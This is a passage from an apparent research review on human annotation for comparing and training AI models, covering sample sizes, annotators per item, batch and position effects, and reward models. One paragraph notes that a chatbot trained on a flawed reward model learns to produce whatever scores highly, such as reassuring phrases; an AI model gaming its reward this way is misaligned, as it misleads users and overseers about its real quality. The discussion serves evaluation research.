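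Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) concluded more optimistically, in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, that 50 texts are enough to tell which of two summarising models people prefer. The two papers mostly agree once you account for the margin between the models. GPT-4 beat a rival in 79% of comparisons on one set of news articles, and by Lee's formula, detecting such a lead takes only 31 judgements. Two other models were much closer, at 54% to 46%, and detecting that difference would take more than 1,600 judgements.

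Shaib and colleagues tested sample size by drawing smaller sets from 100 texts and checking whether the winner stayed the same. This shows whether 50 texts produce the same winner as the full 100, but in a close contest the full 100 could also favour the wrong model. Surprisingly, they found no reversals with 50 texts, although a 54% lead should often disappear in samples that small. In some cases, the question annotators were asked affected the result more than the sample did. One model lost to GPT-4 with 21% of overall preferences but won with 76% when annotators chose the summary that best captured the main details.

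### More items or more annotators per item?

A developer with money for 1,000 labels can have one person judge each of 1,000 outputs or ten people judge each of 100. If the goal is an average, such as a win rate or a harm rate, a simple formula favours more outputs:

variance of the average = (K × variance between items + variance between labels on one item) / total labels

When the total number of labels is fixed, the variance grows with the number of labels per item (K), because repeated labels on one output add no information about other outputs. Riley and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where rating each translation once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many translations twice.

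*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. The study used real and simulated labels to find how best to use a fixed labeling budget to distinguish a better model from a worse one. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one performance measure. The smallest sufficient budget almost always included more than ten labels per item.

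Much of the disagreement comes from how performance is measured. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) explains that more items are generally better for matching the majority label, while more annotators per item are better for capturing the range of opinion. One person's label can't show whether a joke offends 10% of people or 45%, however many other jokes that person judges. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even five to ten labels per item are too few for many common measures.

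The most relevant result for batch work comes from a follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used toxicity labels that people had given social media comments in batches of 20. They resampled the labels to imitate two models, one with 30% of its responses changed at random, and measured how many labels a statistical test needed to identify the worse one.

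When the simulation drew labels for each comment separately, 500 were enough to detect the difference in accuracy. When it drew batches together with the people who had labelled them, it took 2,500. The true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold, because the researchers tried only certain numbers, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500.

If we treat it as a design effect, a fivefold increase with batches of 20 implies a correlation of about 0.21 between labels in a batch, ten times the 0.02 used in the earlier examples. Even a twofold increase implies about 0.05. The correlation may be higher for toxicity than for other kinds of label because people's standards for toxicity differ widely. The result shows that a developer who ignores batches can badly underestimate how many labels a comparison needs. Having each annotator judge both models would reduce that number. The simulation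 only captures whatever the labels in a batch have in common, so it doesn't show that long batches tire people.

### Are batch effects large enough to change a ranking?

Some of these effects are as large as the differences developers try to measure. The table compares false gaps that a badly arranged study could create with real gaps from the same field.

| Arrangement | Possible false gap | Real gap for comparison |
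|---|---|---|
| Annotators judge one search engine before dawn and another at midday | Up to 6.5 points out of 100 | A few points between versions of Bing |
| One translation system always appears beside strong rivals | Up to 1.4 points out of 100 | 0.6 points between the top two systems |
| One model is always on the left, with novice annotators | About 5.5 points in the win rate | Median of 7.2 points in close Arena contests |
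| One model is always on the left, with experienced annotators | About 0.5 points in the win rate | Median of 7.2 points in close Arena contests |

None of these effects would reverse a typical Arena result, where the leader is 32 points above an even split. They matter in close contests, where a developer is most likely to need human judgements. The figures for position bias come from pages of search results, so the bias could be larger or smaller for chatbot answers.

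Randomizing the order and sides of outputs would remove most of the false gap in every row. It doesn't help when the error depends on the outputs themselves. If side-by-side screens lead people to favour longer answers, the model with longer answers gains an advantage wherever it appears. The choice of annotators can also change the result: the annotator filter reportedly flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels.

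This kind of error affects a reward model more than a ranking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point to research showing that training can amplify flaws in a reward model. The chatbot learns to produce whatever scores highly, so a slight preference for reassuring phrases in the labels could become a strong habit. In a ranking of existing models, the same preference would only move some of them up or down.

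### Has anyone tested the link from batches to reward models?

No published study seems to have trained reward models on preference labels from different batch lengths, set sizes or stages of a session and compared the results. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that temporary changes in annotators' state could persist through reward modelling, but they don't train any reward models to check.

The nearest experiment with human preference labels varied how annotators were trained, not how outputs were batched. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), some participants learned to judge behaviour by a particular rule, while a control group did not. One rule was based on regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Reward functions learned from the labels of people taught this rule led to near-optimal behaviour more often than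 those learned from the control group's labels. Annotation conditions can therefore affect what a system learns, but teaching people a rule is a much stronger intervention than adding 50 items to a batch.

The studies with artificial flips can't fill the gap either, because they assume a pattern of error. If tired annotators flip labels at random, the differences between the reward model's scores will mostly shrink, but if the annotators start to favour shorter answers, the model will learn to score shorter answers higher.

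A developer could test whether fatigue affects trained models by extending the direct test described earlier, in which each item comes early in the session for some annotators and late for others. They would train several reward models on the early labels and several on the late ones, using the same number of labels for each model, then test them all on new pairs that careful annotators had judged in short sessions. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure because it might fall by only one percentage point if late labels had 10% more flips. Detecting that reliably could take about 33,000 test pairs for each group of models if the groups were tested on different pairs. A difference would be more likely to show up in the gap between the scores a model gives the two responses in a pair, and in how strongly its scores correlate with response length.
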